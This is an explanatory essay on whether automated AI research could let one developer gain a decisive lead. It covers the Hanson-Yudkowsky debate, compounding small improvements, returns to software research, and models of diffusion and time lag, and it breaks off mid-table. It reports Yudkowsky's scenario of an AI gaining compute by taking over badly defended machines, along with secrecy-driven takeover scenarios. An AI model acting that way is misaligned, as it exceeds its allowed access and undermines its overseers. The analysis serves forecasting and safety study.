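# Automated AI research and the build-up of small improvements in one developer

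## What did the argument from many small innovations claim?

Automated AI research means that AI agents, programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. A developer that ran many such agents and kept their findings to itself might improve its systems faster than its competitors could improve theirs. Long before such agents existed, people who study advanced AI debated whether one developer could leave the others behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted it. He argued that innovation comes mostly in small steps, which many teams make and which soon spread to other teams, so nobody gets far ahead.

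Innovation is *granular* when progress consists of many small improvements, none of which is decisive alone. Cars became more fuel-efficient this way, through better tyres, lighter panels, finer fuel injection and many other adjustments. Innovation is *lumpy* when a few large discoveries account for most of the value, as with the first nuclear weapons. *Diffusion* is the spread of an improvement, by any route, from the developer that found it to others, as when a phone maker takes apart a competitor's new handset and copies the hinge. An outcome is *multipolar* when several developers or states hold comparable power, as the great powers of nineteenth-century Europe did. It is *unipolar* when one of them holds power that the others together cannot check, roughly as humans do over the other apes.

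### Hanson's case

Hanson set out the argument in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it goes from unremarkable to overwhelming before anyone can respond. Both thought very fast growth was possible, but they disagreed about whether it would happen inside one project or across a whole economy.

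Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, and it refines its tools in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If the tools were research agents, UberTool would be very nearly the AI laboratory whose prospects are now in dispute.

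The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a skilled team that tried this for years, and in 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few groups have had such a head start on so general a technology. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at building tools. Hanson wrote that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. He did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much.

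The argument so far is that the value lies in small innovations and that many developers make them. Its third claim is that these innovations spread between developers. New technologies begin in many different styles and then converge on common standards, and developers with common standards can more easily understand and use what leaks from one another. They also buy inputs from each other, and they can swap shares or information if they fear being left behind. In Hanson's view, a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats an established group whose members pool their improvements. He imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers and common standards, whose systems improve mostly by accumulating more and better content. Such an industry might grow very fast as a whole, but it is hard to picture one project in it getting far ahead of the others.

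He allowed that one team might make the key advances alone if progress depended mostly on a handful of deep insights into the architecture of AI systems, each making the next easier to find. Even then, he thought the number of insights required was daunting. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and he judged that nowhere near enough for a takeover. He saw AI research as endless permutations of a few recycled ideas.

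Hanson returned to the question about ten years later, after the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without human examples and played better than predecessors that had used them. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for sudden local leaps. Hanson answered that one large event is weak evidence about a whole distribution, just as one large earthquake should barely change estimates of how earthquakes vary in size, though two big leaps in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed a test using citations. A paper in *Science* had reported that after dividing each article's citations by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines fall on the same, roughly lognormal curve. Hanson reasoned that larger advances should collect more citations, so if progress in machine learning were unusually concentrated in a few large advances, its citations should depart from that curve,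 and he expected that they would not.

This was a forecast and was not based on a count. Hanson also acknowledged that the other side could explain away such a result if citations followed an advance's rank within its field, because every field would then look alike however lumpy it was. He thought that unlikely, and suggested patents as a more direct measure. Unpublished improvements cannot be cited, so the test could come out as Hanson expected and still leave open how much one developer holds privately.

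One of his readers raised a different objection. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and together they took its yield from zero to about 22 kilotons, though none would have added anything alone. The example shows that small steps can produce a large jump when a threshold separates a device that works from one that does not, but it is unclear how often AI progress has such thresholds.

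### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's argument was about feedback, not about one brilliant discovery that wins everything. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he compared two ways of holding a bond. If the owner keeps the investment constant, the returns add up in a straight line, y = m·t. If the owner uses the returns to buy more bonds, the investment grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the compound-interest curve y = e^(m·t). So far, human brains have done all the research, and they stay about the same. An AI that could rewrite its own methods could use the results of its research to become a better researcher. He expected this loop either to fizzle out, because improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to run away. A gentle curve in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he thought improbable.

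He added several things that could turn a slow improver into a fast one. An AI might suddenly gain far more computing power, for instance by renting machines or taking over badly defended ones. It would then think faster, and every later improvement to its code would have a larger effect because it would run on all the new hardware. He expected another jump once the AI could do AI theory as human researchers do. He declined to put numbers on any of this, since real trajectories would have too many bottlenecks and sudden gains. His claim that an improver either fizzles or explodes therefore rests on intuition. As one reader noted under *Hard Takeoff*, the constant m can take any value, and the equation has no threshold between slow growth and fast.

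Feedback alone does not make one project win, because a whole economy might speed up together. So Yudkowsky also argued that gains would be hard to share and would stay where they arose. AI programs in 2008 had very different designs, so one program could not use another's learned knowledge or code changes. It was much easier for a system to modify itself than to sell the modification to a system of another kind. On this view, improvements and the further gains that build on them stay local, and one project can improve itself faster than others can share improvements with it. Even if diverse AIs did learn to trade improvements, he thought, humans would be left out, since nobody can install a new algorithm in a brain.

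Hanson objected that everyday economic growth is full of loops in which one thing speeds another. Cheaper transport allows more specialisation, for example, and specialisation improves transport. Yet overall growth is usually steady and exponential, partly because people pick the easy gains first. He also expected AI developers to share gains more easily as they converged on common standards, as other industries had. They have largely done so. The leading language models of recent years share a basic design, the transformer, and their builders draw on many of the same published methods. Incompatible designs are therefore no longer a good reason to expect gains to stay with one developer. Secrecy might be, but Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed it only in passing. When Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years, Hanson pointed out that the world might then have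 a year to see the AI and destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was hard but hardly unheard of.

Yudkowsky's most useful writing on the subject is a short comment that sorts technologies into three kinds. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody wins outright even if the participants share nothing. In the second, progress is steeper. Without sharing, one participant pulls ahead and dominates through compounding gains, but with sharing even the leader controls only a small part of the progress. In the third, progress comes in sudden jumps or is naturally hard to share, and someone ends up with the option of taking over despite everyone's efforts to trade. This kind includes the case where a participant quietly stops sharing, builds up private advantages and keeps watching what the others publish. Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology was probably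 of the second kind and that AI was of the third.

### Size, place and speed of spread

Yudkowsky allowed that when progress is fast but has no sudden jumps, sharing decides the outcome, and somebody can win without a big discovery. This suggests separating three claims in Hanson's argument, about how big each innovation is, where it is made and how fast it spreads. Hanson had separated them himself early in the debate, when he listed the things that make the best competitor in a market pull further away from the rest. His list had separate entries for lumpy design, differences in resources, the number of competitors, cumulative advantage (earlier wins that help a firm win again) and leaks of information. Yudkowsky accepted every entry and added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input.

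A simple calculation shows how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Suppose each improvement makes a system better by a fraction *s*. The leader finds *a* improvements per year, and a developer that is behind, the follower, finds *b*. No two developers find the same improvement, and each improvement reaches everyone else after *d* years. All developers then have every improvement more than *d* years old, and each also has its own newer ones. The leader's system is therefore better than the follower's by a factor of (1 + *s*)^((*a* − *b*)·*d*).

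| Gain from each step | Leader's steps a year | Follower's steps a year | Delay before a step spreads | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 6 months | none |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 6 months | 9.4 times |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 1 month | 1.5 times |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 100 | 6 months | 9.4 times |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Halving the size of the steps while doubling their number leaves the advantage unchanged. The advantage depends on the difference between the two developers' rates of discovery, and on the delay. Small steps do make it hard to win by luck, because a team that expects 500 small finds a year will seldom miss that number by more than a tenth, whereas a team waiting for one great discovery may get it this year or never. But a developer can still win by finding more small improvements than anyone else and holding on to them.

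Small improvements lead to a multipolar outcome only if two more premises are true. Several developers must find improvements at comparable rates, and those improvements must reach the followers before the leader has added many more.

The argument needs both premises. The formula gives no advantage if the rates are equal or the delay is zero, but it holds the rates fixed. If a developer's private improvements also help it find the next ones, a small difference between otherwise equal teams will grow unless the improvements leak quickly. If only one developer is finding improvements, fast leaks keep the others close only for as long as the leaks continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that a leader need not out-innovate all its followers combined.

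In Hanson's account, thousands of small insights came from a large community because no single firm could employ enough people to find them. Automated research could reduce this dispersion, since a laboratory with enough computing power can run many copies of one model and so may be able to reproduce something like that community internally. But Hanson's community included users as well as builders, and agents can replace the people who write the code more easily than the customers who discover what is wrong with it.

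Under the formula, if automation multiplies the leader's rate of discovery by ten and nothing else changes, a six-month delay leaves the leader with ten times as many improvements that its rivals lack. Most of the routes on Hanson's list also depend on contact with outsiders, such as suppliers, partners and competitors who study the product. An improvement that agents find and that the laboratory uses only in its own research can avoid many of these routes. But automation could also shorten the delay, because followers can use agents to copy or rediscover the leader's improvements.

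Hanson could be right that most of the value in machine learning, as in other fields, lies in small steps, and one developer could still end up far ahead without its agents discovering anything large. His own forecast depended on innovations spreading. He expected growth to jump worldwide rather than in one place, unless the barriers to sharing innovations became more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than like those farmers and industrialists had faced. Chimpanzees had no way to take up what the human line had gained, whereas farming and industry spread by imitation as well as by conquest.

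## How could one laboratory's agents add up small improvements into a large one?

Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the chips used for training can then run a very large number of copies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the hardware used to train a frontier model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, each producing about ten words a second. They expected many millions of copies within a few years. By comparison, they thought that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people worldwide did AI software research of any kind, few of them on the most capable systems.

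"Software" here means everything in an AI system apart from the chips. One copy of an agent might change the architecture (the layout of the network), while another filters the training data differently. Others might rewrite a kernel (a short routine that does one basic calculation on the chip), speed up the code for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, or repair the tools the agents use. Most attempts fail, and a typical success might make training 1% cheaper.

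If a new method reduces the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run more copies. If it reduces the cost of training, the laboratory can train a larger model for the same money, and larger models are usually more capable. In this research feedback loop, the new model then replaces the old one in the agents, so the next round of research has more and better agents.

Eth and Davidson acknowledged that early agents might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. They expected this stage to be short, because efficiency gains would reduce the computation needed and because agents that barely match people at the hardest research tasks will already be far better at the others. Human researchers can also move to the tasks that agents do badly. If agents handle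 95% of the tasks and the researchers all turn to the remaining 5%, those tasks get twenty times as much human attention as before.

### What a pile of 1% gains is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two laboratories start out equally efficient, and that one's agents find 300 private improvements while the other's find 200, each raising efficiency by 1%. Each improvement multiplies the efficiency already reached, so the first laboratory becomes 1.01^300, or about 20, times as efficient as it was, and the second 1.01^200, or about 7, times. The first is then about 2.7 times as efficient as the second, although each improvement was small. If the gains merely added up, the two would become 4 and 3 times as efficient, and the first would be only a third more efficient than the second.

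Gains multiply in this way when each of them applies to the whole cost, and many do not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a system that needs two processes, whose costs add, when AI can improve only one of them. Suppose that each process accounts for half of the original cost and put all the 1% gains into one half:

| Gains of 1% found | Efficiency if every gain applies to the whole cost | Efficiency if every gain applies to the same half |
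|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.3 times | 1.76 times |
| 300 | 19.8 times | 1.90 times |
| Advantage of the larger pile | 2.7 times | 1.08 times |

The half that nobody improved now makes up almost the whole bill, so a hundred more discoveries in the other half gain only 8%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while agents work through the parts they are good at, then slows when the other parts become the bottleneck. Some parts also have little room to improve, such as a kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency and can at most double in speed. The group expects agents to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where checking is harder, as with new architectures. So a laboratory needs agents that find gains across the whole system, including the parts that are hard to test.

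The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives a little evidence about the price of such gains. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, interviewed contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, 300 gains would cost $750,000, which is little for a large laboratory, though experiments on a tiny model are much cheaper than experiments near the frontier. METR also gave the task to agents. They found the first gains cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars, and their returns fell much faster than the returns to paying people. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it fits what Cunningham and a colleague call the apple-picking model, in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then gain almost nothing from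 further searching.

### Returns to software research

The loop speeds up only if better agents find gains faster than the gains run out. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality *S* is then proportional to *Q*^*r*, where *Q* is cumulative research effort. An improvement that makes agents smarter counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

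Their example starts with one agent that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two agents. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take 8 months. Physical limits would stop progress long before it became infinite, but it would be very fast until then. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where each doubling needs twice as much research as the last and has twice as many agents to do it.

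More generally, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, if the chips stay the same and agents do all the research. Say the first doubling takes a month. With *r* = 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With *r* = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but the agents still achieve about a thirtyfold improvement in a little under a year.

Yudkowsky's bond with reinvested interest is the case *r* = 1. As he argued, growth is exactly steady only at this value, but growth that fizzles out can do so slowly and still matter a great deal. Eth and Davidson think the thirtyfold year may be roughly comparable to current annual growth in AI capacity from better software, better chips and more spending combined.

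Eth and Davidson estimate *r* from history by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software efficiency. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had already done this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Its median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. From these estimates, Eth and Davidson put *r* at about 1 to 4. They then cut it to roughly 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more chips for experiments every year, while the number of chips in their scenario is fixed.

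They concluded that a software intelligence explosion, their name for accelerating progress on fixed hardware, was "at least decently likely" if nobody deliberately prevented it, though they said one could not be confident either way. Their final range has 1 well inside it, so the data alone do not establish that conclusion, which also depends on how far agents can work around a shortage of chips.

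### Experiments need chips

An agent with an idea for a better training method has to test it, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many agents but the same chips, most of the agents would be waiting to run their experiments.

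Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* in two ways in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. When they measured research effort by counting papers, their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, though with very wide ranges. They also measured it using OpenAI's staff and spending on computing. In natural logarithms, OpenAI's spending on computing grew by about 1.3 a year (a factor of 3.7), its staff by 0.85 (a factor of 2.3), and the efficiency of language-model training by 1.1 (a factor of 3). They weighted computing at two-thirds and staff at one-third because they reckoned that about two-thirds of research money went on computing. Research input then grew by about 1.15 a year, which makes *r* 1.1 / 1.15, or just under 1.

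That figure describes a period when both labour and experiments were growing. Automation on fixed chips increases only labour, which has a weight of one-third. Under the standard economic formula that Ho and Whitfill used, which lets each input partly replace the other, this cuts the effective value of *r* to a third, and all their estimates drop below 1. If labour and experiments could not replace each other at all, the loop would fail however high *r* was.

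Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative price. Two versions of their model gave conflicting results, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them each year. Laboratories can learn about large systems from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Agents could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Some software, such as prompts and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps), takes few chips to improve.

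The first reply matters most, and it depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful. If testing an idea always takes a model of some fixed size, every efficiency gain allows more tests, and the cut by a factor of three largely disappears. If the test must be a fixed fraction of the size of the newest training run, efficiency gains go into larger runs and the number of tests stays the same. Nobody outside the laboratories has good data on which is closer to the truth.

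Ho and Whitfill add that adding researchers cannot speed up some work. Even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher behind the early GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Training a model can take months. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory can use part of each gain to train faster. With a thirtyfold improvement, for example, it could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. They think training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

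Ho and Whitfill do not claim to have ruled out an explosion. Their counts leave out ideas from elsewhere, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came from computer vision. Including slower-growing academic research would probably raise *r*. They want laboratories to run experiments instead, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much they discover.

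### Whether the loop is strong enough now

Eth and Davidson ask what happens after agents have taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the present, when people still do much of it. They look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips.

Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that it takes to reach a given level of ability, and let *C* be the capability of the resulting AI. The stock of past discoveries affects the rate of new ones directly, usually by making them harder to find. It also affects them through *C*, because more efficient algorithms make more capable agents, and those agents do better research. Progress in *A* accelerates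 by itself when

(elasticity of discovery to *A*) + (elasticity of discovery to *C*) × (elasticity of *C* to *A*) > 1.

With some rearrangement, and on the assumption that people, agents and experiments combine into a single quantity of research effort, this becomes a product of three terms that someone could in principle measure:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

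The return to research plays the same role as *r*. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing power for experiments. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests and rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective training compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than that.

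The evidence suggests that each point has made engineers less than 15% faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as fast. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They therefore judge that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they also think the gain from each point has been rising.

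The result depends heavily on the calculation's assumptions. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research inputs still only triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain exceeds it. But research inputs may also be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and ask the laboratories to publish the missing numbers.

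This result is compatible with Eth and Davidson's because the two papers mostly describe different stages of automation. When agents do all the research on fixed chips, and experiments are not a bottleneck, research effort rises in step with software. The last two terms then multiply to 1, compared with about 0.6 on the present figures, and the condition becomes *r* > 1. The loop should get stronger as agents take over more of the work.

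A self-sustaining loop could still be narrow. Agents might become much better at work that is easy to check, such as optimising code, without improving much at anything else.

Some algorithmic gains also need scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimated that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case as *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, and then capability stays at *T*² until the laboratory gets more chips. The real limit may be less strict. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs kept getting larger, and agents with a fixed budget might look for algorithms that suit small runs.

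### Why one laboratory would find more than its rivals

If every laboratory ran the same loop with the same resources, they would all speed up together. The amount of extra research a laboratory would need for a large lead in software depends on *r*. If no ideas spread between laboratories, one that has done *x* times as much research as its rival has software *x*^*r* times as good. To get the 2.7-fold advantage of the earlier example, it would need 2.7 times as much research at *r* = 1, about 1.6 times at *r* = 2, and more than 7 times at *r* = 0.5. Finding 300 gains where a rival finds 200 can therefore take far more than 1.5 times as much effort, because later gains are harder to find.

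More chips are the most obvious source of extra research effort, because a laboratory can use them both to run agents and to test what the agents propose. Under Ho and Whitfill's weights, doubling only the number of agents raises research input by about a quarter, while doubling both the agents and the chips for experiments doubles it. A laboratory with more chips can also benefit from improvements that help only in very large training runs. A rival with fewer chips could copy the same method but would not get the full benefit.

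Better agents do more with the same chips. If each point on the Epoch index adds 9% to research productivity, agents that are five points ahead do about one and a half times as much research. A laboratory gets this advantage through internal deployment, which means using its best model in its own work before or instead of releasing it. The extra research then goes into the next model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single firm also has an economic loop, in which better models bring in revenue that buys chips. But a laboratory that keeps its best agents to itself gives up some of that revenue, though investors now pay for much of what the laboratories spend. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between firms could lead to large gaps in what their systems can do.

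A laboratory's record of past experiments is harder to value. Most research computing goes to runs that never become a product, and many of those show only that an idea does not work. If half of a rival's experiments test ideas the leader has already ruled out, the rival needs twice the computing power to test as many new ones. Eth and Davidson expect agents to study each result in depth and combine it with all the others, which no human team could do for tens of thousands of runs. Such a record would be worth more to a laboratory with many agents than to one with few. It would lose much of its value if the field moved to a new kind of architecture, because old failures might then be a poor guide to what works.

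## When does a lead in ideas become a lead in time?

A laboratory whose agents find more improvements than its rivals' agents will move ahead, and some people think that nobody could then catch it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools. According to one, the dominance doctrine, AI systems will eventually do most of the work of AI research, and from then on any gap between the leading developer and the others "could only grow over time", so even a small lead at that moment would become impossible to close. The paper describes this view without adopting it, and cites as an example an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

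Such a gap can be measured in two ways. The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's best system is than the follower's at the same moment. If capability comes from accumulated discoveries, this is a lead in ideas. The *time lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. If the follower's newest system in June matches what the leader had in March, the lag is three months, whether the leader's system has since become slightly better or a hundred times better. The dominance doctrine is about the capability gap, and a growing capability gap does not imply a growing time lag.

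### Private ideas and public ones

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one project could get far ahead even if progress was gradual and many projects contributed to it. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. People had often told him that in such a world no project could pull ahead unless it innovated faster than the rest of the world combined.

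He answered with a toy model in which each project discovers ideas at its own rate, publishes some and keeps the rest private. A project can use every public idea plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most ideas in total.

Suppose there are ten projects (the numbers here are invented). Nine of them find 10 ideas a year each and publish half. The tenth finds 15 and also publishes 5. After three years there are 150 public ideas. The tenth project has these plus 30 of its own, for a total of 180, while each of the others has 165. The other nine have together found 270 ideas, six times the leader's 45, but the leader is still 15 ideas ahead of each of them, and its lead grows by 5 ideas a year. If having more ideas also helps a project find new ones faster, the lead grows more quickly.

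The nine could overtake the leader by pooling their private ideas, which would give them 285. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be harder to build than a trade bloc, because AI progress depended on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that succeeded would simply be another project. His reason for doubting coalitions is weaker if agents do the research, because their findings are already files that someone could copy to a partner. Rival companies or states might still not trust each other enough to share them.

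Much then depends on how long the leader can keep its ideas private. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a little more frequent while research went ten to a hundred times faster, since the people and institutions would be much the same as today. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also expected investors to support a leader that sold little for several years, as Google's parent company had supported DeepMind. In his scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead of the next one, and leaks and sales cut this to six months, but by then progress is so fast that six months is an enormous lead. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, though he said he was not very confident.

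### The same hoard measured on the clock

A few months later Kokotajlo decided that a key step was wrong and withdrew it. He had confused a lead counted in private ideas with a lead counted in years. If each developer's stock of ideas grows by 10 a year, a leader with 30 private ideas is three years ahead, because three years ago it had 30 fewer. If the stocks grow by 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put it only 0.3 years ahead, or less than four months. It would need 300 private ideas to be three years ahead.

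He compared two developers who share nothing to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway slip road, one entering three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from the public stock and 10% from its own work, its lead in ideas still grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks a great deal.

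At 100 new ideas a year, 10 of them its own secrets, the leader in this example would need 27 years to raise its stock of secret ideas from 30 to 300 and regain the lost time, even if the follower discovered nothing privately. Kokotajlo was writing about a soft takeoff, his term for progress like the Industrial Revolution's but ten to a hundred times faster. He concluded that if the leader made only a small part of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century. He still thought a single corporation might manage it if it did a large share of the relevant research from the start, and he suggested 30%.

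His correction assumes that the whole field speeds up. If one laboratory's agents make that laboratory ten times faster and it keeps most of what they find, its rivals speed up only a little. The leader's stock of private ideas then grows with its own speed, and goes from 30 to 300 quite quickly. How the time lag changes therefore depends first on how the two would progress if they shared nothing, and then on how much of the leader's progress the follower also receives.

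### Two developers on the same path

Suppose a follower does exactly what the leader did, three months later, and learns nothing from it. Both are in the research feedback loop with fixed chips and returns to software research, *r*, of 2, so each doubling of software quality takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the leader starts 24 months before the date when software quality would become infinite under this model, its software quality after *t* months is (24 / (24 − *t*))² times its starting level.

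| Month | Leader's software | Follower's software | Leader's advantage | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| 12 | 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 times | 3 months |
| 18 | 16 | 7.1 | 2.3 times | 3 months |
| 21 | 64 | 16 | 4 times | 3 months |
| 23 | 576 | 36 | 16 times | 3 months |

Physical limits would stop the real process well before the last rows, but until then the capability gap widens, as the dominance doctrine predicts. The leader goes from 1.3 times to 16 times the follower's level, but the follower still reaches every level three months after the leader. If progress stops at some limit, the follower reaches it three months later and the gap closes.

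For the gap to widen like this, *r* must also be above 1. At *r* = 1, growth is steady, so if software quality doubles every six months, a leader three months ahead is always about 1.4 times as good as the follower. At *r* = 0.5, quality rises along a straight line, and a leader that starts 1.14 times as good might be only 1.07 times as good two years later. The available estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1, so automated research alone does not guarantee a growing gap, even when no ideas spread.

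A gap can also feed on itself through the wider economy. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, modelled two competing blocs by writing equations for the differences between them. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the central equation is

change in the technology gap = *λ* × (technology gap) + *β* × (deployment gap).

Deployment here means how widely a bloc uses its AI systems in its economy. If *λ* is negative, the follower slowly catches up, partly by imitation. A value of −0.14 a year would halve the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. If *λ* is positive, the leader's better technology helps it build better technology still, so the gap tends to widen on its own.

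Sytsma found that the gap can also grow when *λ* is negative. Better systems are used more widely, and wider use teaches the leader how to improve them, which together can widen the gap faster than imitation closes it. With unconstrained hardware and quickly adjusting investment, this happens when *β* × *ρ* is greater than the product of the two rates at which the gaps would fade by themselves, where *ρ* measures how strongly a better system increases deployment. If both gaps faded at 0.14 a year, that product would be about 0.02, and values of 0.15 for both *β* and *ρ* would exceed it. So a leader might pull away without any self-improving AI. However, Sytsma's equations describe whole economies, and a laboratory that hid its best models would lose some of this effect.

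These equations track only the differences between the blocs, not the speed of either one, so they can show a growing gap without showing whether the follower is further behind in time. Sytsma also assumed that the catch-up effect stays proportional to the gap. A footnote in the report considers a follower whose efforts intensify as it falls further behind. The gap would then grow very large but stay finite, instead of widening endlessly.

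### Sharing puts a ceiling on the lag

In the earlier example, the leader finds 500 improvements a year, the follower finds 50, and each improvement takes six months to spread. The leader has 225 more improvements than the follower. Both developers' stocks grow by 550 a year, because each eventually gets everything, so the leader had the follower's present number of improvements about 4.9 months ago. If agents make the leader ten times faster, it finds 5,000 improvements a year and its lead grows elevenfold to 2,475, but the time lag rises only to 5.9 months. The lag can never exceed six months, because after six months the follower has everything the leader had.

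Ideas do not all spread after the same delay. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, used a smoother rule for diffusion in a study of whether two rival countries could agree to pause AI development. Capability in this model is an index that runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month the follower advances by

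own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The first term grows with the follower's computing power and the ability of its own systems. The second is what the follower copies from the leader each month, a fraction *δ* of the gap between them, so it shrinks as the follower catches up.

If the speeds stay constant, the long-run result is easy to work out. Call the leader's speed *ν* and the follower's own research speed *a*. The gap *G* then changes by *ν* − *a* − *δG* each month. While the gap is small the leader adds to it faster than copying reduces it, and once it is large enough the two effects balance. Gan showed that the gap moves towards

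*G\** = (*ν* − *a*) / *δ*.

Dividing this gap by the leader's speed gives the time lag:

*L\** = (1 − *a*/*ν*) / *δ*.

Since *a*/*ν* cannot fall below zero, the lag cannot exceed 1/*δ*, however fast the leader moves. If the follower copies a tenth of the gap each month and its own research adds one unit a month, this limit is ten months:

| Leader's speed (units a month) | Gap settles at | Time lag settles at |
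|---|---|---|
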